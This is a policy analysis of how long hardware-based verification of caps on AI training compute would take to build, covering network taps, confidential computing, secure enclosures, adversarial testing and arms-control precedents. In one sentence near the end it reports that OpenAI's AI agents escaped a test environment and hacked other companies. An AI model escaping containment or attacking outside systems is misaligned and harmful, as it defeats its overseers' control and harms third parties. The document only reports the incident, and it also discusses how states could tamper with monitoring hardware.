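The difficulty of adding taps depends heavily on which cables need them. Gigamon, which sells monitoring equipment, notes that fitting a tap to an existing network takes the link out of service while technicians reconnect the cables, so operators usually schedule the work for maintenance periods. If each tap takes 15 minutes to fit and test, one technician would need about a week to tap the 150 or so outside links in Cankaya's high-traffic example. A 100,000-chip site would also have about 100,000 optical links between its groups of chips, and tapping those would take 50 people about three months. Inspectors would then have to confirm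 that no other cable bypassed the taps.

Installing taps on outside links within weeks or months therefore looks realistic, at least at a few sites and with finished devices. The rest of the system is further behind. According to Lucid Computing, Amodo rates tap installation, physical security and the security of the recomputation servers as "not on track" in a progress report, and says adversarial testing of recomputation has not started.

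At a single site, setting up and testing the trusted cluster would probably take longer than anything else needed to check inference. Exact recomputation of training could take longer still, but nobody has published a schedule for it. If a treaty required taps between chips at sites worldwide, obtaining enough optical parts could become the slowest step.

Suppose a government waits for an 18-month pilot, runs a 12-month trial on several thousand chips and then spends three months installing the system at its first large site. The lead time is 33 months, even if both tests succeed the first time. Fitting the taps during the trial would save at most three months. Starting the trial before the pilot ended could save more, but the government would risk building the trial around a design that the attackers then broke.

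## Features designed into new chips

A new chip could be designed to sign a record of its own work, or to stop working when its owner exceeds a limit. With a network tap, the verifier has to work out what the chips did from the data that passes between them. These features would help most where taps are hardest to fit, such as in racks wired with copper. They could also let an operator prove compliance without showing its data to anyone. The lead time depends mainly on how much of the chip has to change.

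*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) compares changes to software, to firmware, to parts that technicians add to a finished chip, and to the chip itself. Only a change to the chip itself has to go through the whole design and manufacturing process. That process starts with a specification of what the feature does and who controls it. Engineers then design and simulate the circuits, a factory prints them on silicon, and another plant packages the silicon with its memory. Finally, the chipmaker qualifies the product by testing it for heat, faults and compatibility with existing software. If there is a serious flaw at this stage, the chipmaker may have to correct the design and fabricate the chip again.

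| Change | What engineers have to design | New silicon | Works on chips already in use | Published estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firmware | A permit check or a limit on counted operations | None | Yes, if the chipmaker signs it | 3 to 6 months for a prototype, 1 to 3 years until in use |
| Existing confidential computing | Logs and software to check them | None | Only on chips that support it | None in years |
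| Secure processor and enclosure | Both parts, and their connection to the chip | A small separate processor | Yes, as a retrofit | 1 to 3 years as a retrofit |
| New metering or licensing circuits | The circuits and their place in the chip | The AI chip itself | No | 1 to 4 years to reach all leading designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older chips |

### Firmware and existing counters

Many chips have a feature called Secure Boot, which lets them run only firmware the manufacturer has signed. This prevents an owner from running a version without the permit check, but it also means a government cannot add the check unless the manufacturer agrees to sign it. Other server components, such as network cards, have their own firmware, often from other companies. A government that failed to persuade the main chipmaker could start with one of these components.

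Firmware could also meter the chip's work. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, instructions, data sent over its links and power use. Ansari describes a proposal to compare these counts with a maximum set by a licence. This is the cheapest way to meter a chip, because the circuits already exist. But engineers built the counters for debugging, and firmware interfaces give access to them. Ansari therefore considers this the metering design most vulnerable to cheating, and suggests it for domestic regulation of cooperative companies.

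Even an accurate count, such as a cloud company's billing records, gives only an upper limit on the computation done. To check compliance with a cap on training, the verifier must also find out which chips were used for the same model.

### What confidential computing now covers

Confidential computing lets a customer rent a computer without trusting its owner. The hardware encrypts the customer's data with keys that the owner never holds, and detects any tampering with the protected memory. It also attests to the software by signing a measurement of what was loaded at startup.

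Petrie and Aarne explain how attestation could document a training run. The server's central processor (CPU) and its AI chips use keys stored in the hardware to sign a record of the software they first load. A temporary key then signs all the code and data they load later. An auditor with the complete logs can check the signatures and add up the operations. With more development, software could do this automatically, and the operator would need to release only a certificate that the run stayed under the cap. Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were already working on such records in April 2025.

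At that time, according to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia's version worked only within a single server and not with the company's own Grace CPU. This has since changed, as the table shows.

| Nvidia generation | What one protected system can include |
| --- | --- |
| Hopper (H100, H200) | One chip, or a whole group of connected chips assigned to a single customer |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) in eight-chip servers | 1, 2, 4 or 8 chips, with encryption on the links between them |
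| Vera Rubin in full racks | 72 AI chips and their CPUs |

Independent tests support the Blackwell entry. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) ran two separate protected pairs of B300s on the same server. Within a pair, the chips exchanged 510 gigabytes a second over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) trained models across eight protected B200s.

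The evidence for Rubin comes from Nvidia, which lists confidential computing as a feature of its new Vera CPU but not of Grace, the CPU in its Blackwell racks. Many Blackwell chips therefore sit in racks that cannot offer the full protection. Nvidia launched Rubin in January 2026 with encryption on every connection in the rack, according to StorageReview. By August, Nvidia described the 72-chip rack as in full production.

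A training run large enough to break a cap of 10²⁷ operations would still need about 140 racks, or 10,000 chips, if it lasted ten months and each Rubin chip did the work of ten H100s. On the Blackwell system that Asad and Grunseid tested, confidential mode blocks the direct route between an AI chip and the network, so data for another server has to pass through both servers' CPUs, over an encrypted path that carries only about 10 gigabytes a second per chip. A new standard for connecting devices securely could remove this detour, but the system they tested did not yet support it. Confidential training across many servers is possible in principle, but nobody has published how much it would slow a frontier run.

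### The cost of turning it on

In Asad and Grunseid's single-server tests, confidential mode lengthened training steps by 10% to 13% in a 16-bit number format and by 24% in an 8-bit one. The extra time went to encrypting the data the chips exchanged, while the chips calculated as fast as before. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers might accept 1% to 2% of extra cost ordinarily, 5% to satisfy a regulation and 20% with high-level support. By that standard, a regulator could not easily impose confidential training, but developers might accept it under an agreement that governments care about.

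Confidential mode can slow inference much less, although published figures seem to conflict. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* advertises 98% of normal performance, and Asad and Grunseid measured losses of 1% to 3%. Yin and Wang measured 13% to 27%. The difference comes largely from software. Each transfer between the CPU and the AI chip carries a fixed delay in confidential mode, and ordinary inference programs make many small transfers because these normally take almost no time. In one of Yin and Wang's tests, changing a single setting recovered 57% of the lost speed. Better loading software cut the time to load a large model from 287 seconds to about eight.

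So a government that required confidential computing would also have to give operators time to update their software, though this takes months, not a chip generation. Both teams work for companies in the confidential computing business, and Asad and Grunseid did not test whether the protection withstands attack.

### What attestation leaves out

Attestation documents only the work that an operator chooses to run in confidential mode. If an operator has signed records for 90% of its chips' working time, the other 10% would take 16 years to reach 10²⁷ operations at a site with 50,000 H100s, but little more than six months at a site with the capacity of Colossus 2. Software of this kind can verify how the operator used the hardware, as Petrie and Aarne point out, but it cannot stop the operator from running something else. The verifier therefore needs an account of every chip's time, including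 idle time and repairs.

The trust arrangement also differs from the one Nvidia designed for. A cloud customer wants protection from the machine's owner, but under an agreement between states the operator may be both customer and owner. Yin and Wang found a gap that matters more in that case. On the B300 server, a program called Fabric Manager decides which chips can communicate, but it runs on the owner's side, outside the signed evidence, so a customer cannot check the program or the routes it sets up. A per-chip count doesn't show which chips worked together, and a verifier would have to rely on the operator for that information.

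A rival state would also want to examine the design. Nvidia has published some of the code, but most components remain closed, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of the system.

Confidential computing is the best precedent for how long a hardware security feature takes to mature. Nvidia announced general access to it on the H100 in 2023. Extending it from one chip to a full rack took about three years and two more chip generations, even though Nvidia had paying customers for it. A feature that only governments want could easily take longer.

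### A secure processor in a sealed enclosure

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes controlling an AI chip with a second, simpler processor rather than relying on the chip's own security. The design, called FlexHEG, would put the AI chip, its memory and the secure processor in an enclosure. All data entering or leaving the chip would pass through the secure processor, which could record, encrypt or block it. If somebody opened the enclosure, sensors would trigger a mechanism that erases the secret keys and permanently disables the chip.

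The rules are software, so the parties can change them later. An update would take effect only if an agreed number of parties signed it, such as four out of five. Each processor might need an update every three months to keep its chip running. An owner could always return to a basic set of rules that all sides had permanently approved, so that the other parties couldn't use the required updates to impose ever tighter rules.

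FlexHEG could solve the problem of attributing operations to a model. When one chip sends partial results to another, its secure processor can attach a signed record of how they were computed. The receiving chip's secure processor checks the signature and adds its own chip's work to the record. In principle, this keeps a running count of the model's operations across chips and training runs, so an operator could not evade the cap by resuming training under another name.

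The work of the secure processor depends on where it sits. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its memory, 900 with neighbouring chips over NVLink and 128 over the slower connection that leads to the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption takes about 75 operations per byte. For the NVLink traffic, the cost as a share of the chip's own capacity is

(900 × 10⁹ × 75) ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3%.

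The same calculation gives 11% for the memory traffic and 0.5% for the slower connection. That makes the network card an attractive place for an early version. Operators can already replace it with another maker's card, so the main chipmaker would not have to redesign anything. But a secure network card would miss traffic that stays on NVLink. As with taps, this gap matters more when the cap is lower.

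The enclosure is probably harder to build than the processor. One B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and the enclosure has to let air or liquid carry that heat out without leaving an opening for tools. A larger enclosure is quicker to design, because it doesn't have to fit closely around a particular chip, but the hardware inside needs repairs more often. If one chip in 20 failed each year, a sealed rack of 72 would have a failure about every three months. Technicians would have to open it under supervision, or the rack would need enough spare chips to keep working.

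A tamper-evident enclosure is enough where inspectors have access. Petrie and Aarne think it probably wouldn't need a battery or a self-destruct mechanism. Seals and cameras like those used for nuclear material might be fairly easy to adapt.

Scher and Thiergart estimate a lead time of one to three years for adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips or servers. When Petrie and colleagues proposed FlexHEG in August 2024, they expected the research to take several years. A small demonstration was then being built from ordinary parts costing less than $5,000 per unit, but its builders did not intend it to be fully secure. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne set a goal of large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the largest wave of data-centre construction. That goal now looks out of reach, as a year later Ansari still listed FlexHEG among designs that require research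 and development. Ansari also noted that nobody had worked out how passing all of a chip's traffic through another processor would affect the chip's speed.

Some of the parts also do not work together yet. A retrofitted processor could read an AI chip's memory directly through a spare slot in the server, but Nvidia's confidential mode blocks this access. Unless Nvidia changes this, an operator may have to choose between the retrofitted processor and confidential mode.

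### Circuits for metering and licensing

The most thorough change is to build the limit into the AI chip. In Petrie's proposed design for embedded off-switches, each security block holds a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip works. To renew it, the block generates a random number, and the permit-issuing authority signs a new permit containing that number. The block checks the signature against a key permanently fixed in the silicon, then tops up the allowance. Because the number is new each time, an owner cannot reuse an old permit. If the allowance runs out, the block switches off circuits that the chip needs.

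Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Time is a bigger constraint than silicon area, because the blocks have to sit among the chip's essential circuits, and only the chipmaker can put them there.

Another option is to limit how many chips can work together. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes chips that encrypt the traffic between them, so that a chip can exchange data only with others on an approved list. If no cluster could exceed 10,000 H100s, a run confined to one cluster would take eight years to reach 10²⁷ operations. The verifier would not need to count operations, but would still have to check that the operator was not combining the work of several clusters.

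### How long a chip design takes

Nvidia does not publish its design schedules, so outsiders cannot say how the time divides among specification, design, fabrication, packaging and qualification. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that a major change to a chip's architecture takes three years from design to roll-out. They roughly estimate that adding a feature to all the leading AI chips would take one to four years.

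A company can release new chips every year, even if each generation takes much longer to develop, by working on several generations at once. Nvidia speaks of an "annual cadence" for its AI supercomputers, as Signal Integrity Journal reported at Rubin's launch. If each generation takes three years to develop, a major feature specified in January 2027 would first go on sale around January 2030, and the generations released in the meantime would lack it.

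Designers could perhaps add a smaller feature to a chip generation that is already partway through design. This is a good reason to prefer separate blocks with few connections to the rest of the chip, and to settle the specification early, even if nobody has yet agreed to use the feature. CNAS pointed out that a security feature can remain unused on the chip until governments need it.

### Reconstructing the 2024 estimate

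The 2024 estimate allows 18 months to four years for development, which is how long CNAS thought leading firms would need, with "involved technical effort", to make chips secure enough for governance. Ansari's version adds four years for the chips to spread.

The range is this short because CNAS made three assumptions. First, it assumed that chipmakers would extend functions already on their chips, such as attestation and signed firmware, so the remaining work would mostly be on tamper resistance. Second, it assumed that the chipmakers would do most of the work. Outside laboratories could develop some parts, such as enclosures, but only the chipmakers could put the result into their products. Third, CNAS counted the time from when the chipmakers commit their engineers. It did not expect them to do so unprompted, and suggested that the US government promise them easier access to export markets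 in return.

A later calculation by Petrie and Aarne can be used to check the estimate that new chips take four years to spread. They used Epoch AI's data on the computing power of each Nvidia generation to estimate that older chips stop being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new generation launches. Adding one to four years for design gives a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years, compared with 5.5 to 8 years from the CNAS figures. Aarne helped write both reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

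Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic. They estimate two to five years for new chips with stronger security, including the time for these chips to spread through the world's stock of computing power. The lower end is hard to reconcile with Petrie and Aarne's figures, which imply that displacement alone would take 2.7 years. Finishing in two years would require much faster growth or the removal of old chips.

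Some of what CNAS called for in 2024 now exists. Confidential computing covers a rack instead of a single chip, and Nvidia encrypts the links between chips, which Petrie and Aarne knew of only as a possibility in April 2025. But customers wanted those features for their own reasons. No comparable product offers tamper-evident and tamper-proof hardware for frontier AI chips, and CNAS named such hardware as the main technical challenge. Most of the original estimate's range therefore still lies ahead, nearly three years after January 2024, though the lower end may have shortened a little.

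### How quickly new chips outnumber old ones

A new feature is of limited use while most computing power lacks it. Suppose that the world's AI computing power doubles every *d* months, that every new chip has the feature and that nobody retires an old one. After *t* months, the total has grown by a factor of 2^(t/d) while the old chips' contribution has stayed the same. Their share is therefore

2^(−t/d).

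If computing power doubles every ten months, the share of it without the feature falls to 19% after two years and 4% after four. Petrie and Aarne's range of 2.7 to 3.9 years would correspond to a share of 11% to 4%.

In a fleet that has stopped growing, new chips only replace those that retire. Suppose every chip lasts five years and the chips' ages are evenly spread when a feature is introduced. Two years later, only the chips that were already more than three years old will have retired, so 60% of the fleet still predates the feature. That share falls to 20% after four years and zero after five.

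| Growth of computing power | Share without the feature after 2 years | After 4 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tenfold in two years, no retirement | 10% | 1% |
| Doubling every 10 months, no retirement | 19% | 4% |
| Doubling every 20 months, no retirement | 44% | 19% |
| No growth, five-year lives | 60% | 20% |
| No new chips, no retirement | 100% | 100% |

The first row uses the forecast that Barnett and colleagues cite. Actual growth may be slower, and Petrie and Aarne doubt that the recent pace can continue past 2030, because AI would start to use a significant fraction of the world's electricity. The five-year life is an assumption. Owners may keep chips longer when new ones are scarce, and they may sell retired chips instead of scrapping them.

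Retirement makes little difference at first in a fast-growing fleet, because most of the chips are young. If the fleet's computing power doubles every ten months and chips last five years, 93% of the computing power installed at the start would still be running after two years and 57% after four. Those original chips would become a small share of the total mostly because the total grew.

Whether a small share of old chips is acceptable depends on the rule. If the aim is to monitor whatever counts as the frontier, old chips matter less each year, as Petrie and Aarne assume. But if the rule is a fixed cap of 10²⁷ operations, about 80,000 H100s can reach it in a year, however many newer chips exist. If the 20.2 million frontier chips that Epoch AI counts were each equal to an H100, 80,000 would be 0.4% of them, so one party could break the cap even if the other 99.6% were perfectly controlled.

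The longer the feature takes to reach the market, the more computing power will be installed without it. If the world's computing power doubles every ten months, it grows about twelvefold in three years. If the first chip with the feature goes on sale three years from now, the installed base without it will have about twelve times the computing power of today's.

### Why an agreement could slow replacement

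New chips displace old ones quickly only while manufacturers are making them in large numbers, and an agreement to slow AI development might restrict that production. If it stretched the doubling time from 10 months to 20, the share of computing power without the feature after two years would be 44% instead of 19%. If it stopped production, the share would not fall until the old chips wore out or somebody removed them.

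The parties could avoid part of this by allowing production only of chips with the feature, and only as replacements. For each new chip, the owner would hand over an old one of equal computing power. The fleet's total computing power would then stay the same, and the speed of replacement would depend on how many chips the factories could make and who would pay for them. Requiring the feature before any agreement would be easier, because ordinary growth would add many chips that have it.

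Old chips that remain when an agreement starts need to be retrofitted, stored securely or destroyed. Retrofitting makes most sense for chips that the parties want to keep using at large, declared sites, where the monitors described earlier can cover many chips at once. Petrie and Aarne observe that it may be the only way to include a country that cannot buy the newest Nvidia chips. Retrofits could begin with firmware, where the chips support it, and add taps or a secure enclosure as these become available.

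Storage suits chips that are waiting for a retrofit, or that their owner will give up only if the agreement is reversible. Inspectors could seal the storage site and watch it with cameras, but a government could expel them and put the chips back to work. With 100,000 stored H100s, it would need about ten months to reach 10²⁷ operations, plus the time to reinstall the chips, and other states could use those months to respond. If the cap were 10²⁴ operations, the same chips could exceed it within a day of being switched on, so chips that nobody can monitor would have to be destroyed.

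## Testing against a hostile state

A monitoring device or a new chip can pass all its makers' tests and still be years from use between rival states, because the verifier also needs to know whether it still works after the operator has taken one apart and practised attacking copies of it. The time needed to establish that depends on who the operator is.

### Companies, groups and states

Ansari sorts attackers into three tiers. The least dangerous are companies that want to avoid a licence or a reporting duty. They would mostly use software, for example by altering weakly protected firmware or arranging their workloads so that a classifier mislabels them. They would also have to limit how many people knew, since any employee might report them. Petrie and Aarne cite Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, which involved dozens of employees, as one of the larger known cases. Signed firmware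 and similar protections can in principle deal with this tier, and high-end chips already have them in some form.

Well-resourced non-state groups can physically attack selected chips with equipment anyone can buy. Defences against these attacks take up space on the chip and take time to design. Ansari doubts that the 40,000-transistor security blocks in Petrie's off-switch design leave enough room for these defences.

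A state has specialised laboratories, and it may be able to plant a flaw in a whole production run during design or manufacture. Petrie and Aarne point out that a state subject to verification may even have helped design the device that checks it.

In Ansari's timelines, domestic regulation of companies can start with mechanisms that exist now, but verifying a treaty among many states needs mechanisms that are six to eight years away or more.

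A state could probably afford to alter the thousands of chips needed to break a cap on training, even one at a time, although Ansari takes some comfort from the idea that it could not. Suppose each chip does the work of ten H100s, so that 8,000 of them could reach 10²⁷ operations in a year, and a practised technician needs eight hours to defeat the protection on one. The job would take 64,000 hours, or about 36 technicians working for a year, which a state could easily afford. The cost would be much higher if most attempts destroyed the chip, but Petrie and Aarne consider the cost per device difficult to estimate. A better reason for comfort is that 8,000 altered chips are hard to hide from inspectors.

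### What tamper evidence demands of inspectors

Tamper-evident hardware is useful only if somebody inspects it. If a state had altered 8,000 of its million declared chips, inspectors who examined 400 at random would have a 96% chance of picking at least one altered chip. A lower cap on computation makes their job far harder, because fewer altered chips are enough to exceed it. Ten could exceed a cap of 10²⁴ operations in ten months, and inspectors would have to examine about a quarter of the million chips to have a 95% chance of picking at least one of them.

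These figures apply only if inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine. Petrie and Aarne note that some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, and suggest combining several kinds of protection.

Inspectors also have to know which chips to ask for. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes a registry of chips and random visits to check them. Devices could log when they were switched off, so that the owner has to explain any gaps, and failed devices could go to a trusted facility for destruction. The visits must be frequent enough to catch a violation before it is complete. An annual visit could come too late for a ten-month training run.

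According to Aarne and Petrie, a regime could do without a registry if its devices were perfectly tamper-proof and could always block violations, and if chips without such devices posed no danger. They think it very unlikely that all these conditions will hold when states first rely on the hardware. Petrie and Aarne's technical report concludes that states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures. Nobody can credibly say when an enclosure will be able to resist a state's tampering without inspectors' help.

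The choice between the two depends on what the operator promises. A state that wants others to believe it is complying has to cheat secretly, so evidence of tampering is enough to expose it. Cankaya uses a rule from cryptography for this case, under which cheating is deterred when

chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain.

If the penalty for being caught is five times what a state hopes to gain by cheating, any chance of detection above 20% is enough to deter it. But a government that expected a secret model to decide a war might accept almost any risk. Verification would then give the other side a warning but would not deter the violation.

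To guarantee that a chip cannot break a rule in future, its enclosure would have to disable it before attackers got through. Tamper evidence is not enough, because a state that openly leaves the agreement doesn't care whether inspectors find broken seals. That state could also put thousands of specialists to work on the hardware.

A cap on training can rely on tamper evidence if other states would have time to respond to tampering, which shortens the wait considerably. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a team could adapt existing methods into a usable tamper-evident enclosure within one to three years, with two to ten person-years of work. So where inspectors have access, protection against a state may arrive sooner than a chip that can withstand a weaker attacker without inspections.

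### Each side distrusts the other's hardware

The verifier fears forged evidence because a chip's signature shows only that the chip's key signed a statement, and the manufacturer may have helped its government sign false ones. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that the design of attestation does not rule out such collusion.

The operator fears that the verifier's equipment will be used to steal its models, code or customers' data, and it has reason to demand a stricter test than the verifier. Exceeding a high cap requires compromising thousands of chips, while copying a model may require compromising only one. Finding a broken seal afterwards also does not undo the theft.

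One option is to use a chip that both sides have vetted. Adapting a commercial design may be quickest, but Aarne and Petrie expect commercial designs to have important weaknesses, because chipmakers rush products to market and plan for milder threats. They think a joint, open design, in which each side would have to justify its choices to the other, would be harder to weaken secretly. People have long speculated that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two US encryption standards.

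Petrie and Aarne estimate that designing an open-source processor for this purpose would take 10 to 40 person-years. A team of ten would need one to four years if the work divided evenly. The two sides would then have to check that the factory had built their design. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing one in every 1,000 finished devices, which would give a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. But Baker and colleagues list matching a scanned chip to its design files as an unsolved research problem. A survey by Ilhan and colleagues, cited in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, found that no single technique for checking design or manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable attacker.

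Nuclear arms control is a discouraging precedent. According to Cankaya, researchers in that field have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have failed with all but extremely simple chips.

Another answer is for each side to supply its own device and release a result only if the devices agree, as in the retrofit described earlier. Neither side then has to prove the other's chip is clean. Aarne and Petrie think this would work best between two blocs, and other countries could trust the result if they believed the blocs were not colluding. Both sides would still have to trust the enclosure around the part that compares the results, which might mean putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

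Cankaya expects that engineers could build and attack such systems quickly, but gives no date. The devices need separate suppliers and as little shared code as possible, or one flaw could defeat them all. Nobody has settled how a device would raise an alarm that a hostile state could not suppress.

Physical guarding is the quickest measure to start, because cameras, access controls and guards already exist. Cankaya considers it necessary for the foreseeable future and suggests using guards from diverse backgrounds. Guards can stop somebody from swapping a device, but they cannot see a flaw it arrived with.

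| Answer | What takes the time | Published estimate | Main remaining weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jointly vetted chip | Design, manufacture and proof that the two match | 10 to 40 person-years for the processor's design alone | No accepted way to prove that a complex chip has no hidden flaw |
| Redundant devices from each side | Integrating and attacking the whole system | None; Cankaya expects it to be quick | A flaw that all the devices share |
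| Physical guarding | Agreeing on access and finding guards | None; the methods already exist | Devices compromised before they arrive |

Guarding and redundant devices work best together, because each makes up for the other's main weakness. Using both also avoids the slowest task, proving that a rival's complex chip is clean. An agreement needed within a few years would probably have to rely on both.

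### How long independent testing takes

The closest commercial comparison is the cryptographic coprocessor, a small sealed computer that guards encryption keys. According to Petrie and Aarne, four such devices held the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American security standard for this equipment, in April 2025. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, though researchers had broken an older IBM model.

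These devices show that sealed hardware can pass demanding tests, but not how quickly. Petrie and Aarne do not say how long certification took, and the manufacturers publish little about the devices' defences. AI chips give off so much heat that an enclosure for them could not simply reuse a certified design.

Commercial chips are an even weaker precedent. Attackers with physical access have broken the protections on several of them, and Ansari notes that confidential computing generally does not try to stop sophisticated physical attacks. Chips that have not been broken so far might still be broken later. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that components become much more attractive targets once verification depends on them.

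In the absence of certification times, Lucid Computing's 18-month project is a useful reference point for independent testing. It covers only two servers, and fixing what the attackers find could take much longer. If testers attack a design, wait for repairs and then attack again, the total is

rounds × attack time + (rounds − 1) × repair time.

Suppose testing takes three rounds of four months each, with repairs between rounds. If the flaws are in software and each repair takes two months, the whole process takes 16 months. If each repair requires a new chip and takes a year, it takes 36 months. A silicon flaw found after deployment is worse, because nobody can patch it. This favours keeping the hardware simple and putting complicated functions in software that the parties can update.

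Eighteen months without a reported successful attack would show that the device is hard to break, but a state might still have broken it without disclosing it. Cankaya points out that an attacker can practise in secret on a replica and use only the methods that have proved reliable. Aarne and Petrie would give security researchers randomly selected devices to attack, and reward teams, including intelligence agencies, that compromise the production process. But an agency that found a serious flaw might well prefer to keep it for its own use.

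### Measuring false alarms before an agreement

A check can fail because of cheating, a random memory error or a mistake in the checking software, and the failure alone doesn't show which. Cankaya warns that the system deters less if a cheat can always blame a malfunction. But if the verifier treats every malfunction as cheating, the agreement soon collapses. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons as an example of the danger of escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

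Such disputes could arise often in large clusters. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's Llama 3 training run, which used 16,000 H100s and was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems. At the same rate per chip, a site with 100,000 chips would have about 54 interruptions a day. Some would require a technician to open a server, which can look much like tampering. The parties therefore have to test their repair procedures along with the device.

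Showing that false alarms are rare takes a large trial. Suppose a site has 100,000 monitors and the parties can tolerate one false alarm a week in total. Each monitor can then average at most one false alarm per 100,000 weeks. If the monitors were exactly that reliable, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 300,000 monitor-weeks would be e⁻³, or about 5%. A trial of that size without a false alarm would therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the monitors were good enough. With 1,000 monitors, the trial would take nearly six years. With 10,000, it would take 30 weeks, but a trial on that scale is already a large deployment.

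The parties could shorten the trial by acting only when two different monitors agree, because neither would then need to be as reliable. This fails if the same fault sets off both monitors. The parties could also remove some causes of false alarms in advance. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) argues that exact recomputation, described earlier, would stop a cheating party from blaming rounding differences.

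False alarms do the most damage when hardware responds to them automatically. If one enclosure in 1,000 wrongly detected tampering each year and destroyed its chip, a site with 100,000 separately enclosed chips would lose 100 a year. The design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) makes destruction optional. The enclosure could instead erase its secret keys, leaving the chip unable to sign claims.

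Some alarms will remain unexplained even after a good trial. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on a series of steps, each disclosing more than the last, that reliably ends in a finding of either error or malice. Agreeing on those steps would be much harder after one side had accused the other.

### How AI changes the timetable

AI can speed up parts of the testing. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) surveys how language models can help check a chip's design before manufacture, from identifying what needs protection to writing tests and material for formal proofs. Engineers still do much of this work by hand.

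How much time AI would save depends on which steps it can speed up. If it halved both the attack time and the repair time in the software example above, testing would take eight months instead of 16. In the chip example, if each repair still took a year because a factory had to make new silicon, halving the attack time would only reduce the total from 36 months to 30. The trial for false alarms would still take 30 weeks, because the monitors have to run for that long.

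Cankaya expects hostile states to use AI in cyberattacks. The networked parts of a verification system, such as the servers that issue permits or check locations, are most at risk. Hacking alone would not defeat a chip's sealed enclosure, because opening it without leaving a trace requires physical access. Cankaya proposes a network tap with fixed circuits and no software, which would give hackers much less to attack.

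Security tests will also go out of date faster. A system that withstood every attack in January might not withstand attacks that use the models available in December, so the parties would have to keep retesting it for as long as they relied on it.

Better AI also gives the verifier a lasting advantage, because Cankaya's design lets the verifier ask to recheck old records with newer software. A cheater would therefore have to fool tools that do not exist yet. This helps only if the cheating passed through a tap and left a record.

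## Laws, company cooperation and inspectorates

Even a monitoring device that has withstood every attack is useless to a verifier who is not allowed to enter the building. A statute or treaty must give someone the right to check. The verifier then needs access to particular sites and cooperation from the companies that own them and know where the cables run. Someone must also hire and train the inspectors. These steps can come years apart, so the date a law or treaty takes effect is a poor guide to when anyone can rely on it.

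### Domestic laws

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. The Commission could not enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, until 2 August 2026, more than five years after the proposal. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must notify the Commission. The Commission can now evaluate such models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. But the Act does not provide for meters or taps in data centres, so the count of operations still comes from the developer.

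Illinois moved faster. In July 2026 its governor signed a law that requires large AI developers to undergo independent audits every year. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028, about a year and a half after the governor signed it. The Chip Security Act would allow one year for its main requirement.

The White House Accord is quicker still, because it is voluntary. Companies signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026, and six of them, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, have until 31 December to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until the end of January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before the standards they will audit against are settled. Standards can take much longer to write. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) reports that an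 international standard on managing AI risks took four to five years, which the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, called far too long.

Domestic delays after adoption thus range from three months to two years. But none of these measures would verify a cap on training, and even a law in force can fail to cover important events. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked other companies. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, neither California's nor New York's law on frontier AI would have required OpenAI to report this.

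### Four arms-control precedents

Between rival states, the right to check comes from a treaty. Four arms-control regimes give some idea of how long that takes.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and opens chemical plants to inspection. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, which are audits and inspections of their nuclear material by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty relies on a worldwide network of monitoring stations.

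| Regime | Talks to signature | Signature to entry into force | Entry into force to working verification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INF Treaty | 7 years (autumn 1980 to December 1987) | 6 months (June 1988) | 1 month to the first inspection, 3 months to finish the first round |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Nearly 13 years (March 1980 to January 1993) | 4 years and 3 months (April 1997) | About 2 months to the first planned inspections in the United States |
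| IAEA safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Nearly 3 years (August 1965 to July 1968) | 20 months (March 1970) | 2 years to the first safeguards agreement, 7 years for much of Western Europe |
| Test-ban network | Under 3 years (January 1994 to September 1996) | Not in force after 30 years | 91% of stations certified by the end of 2025 |

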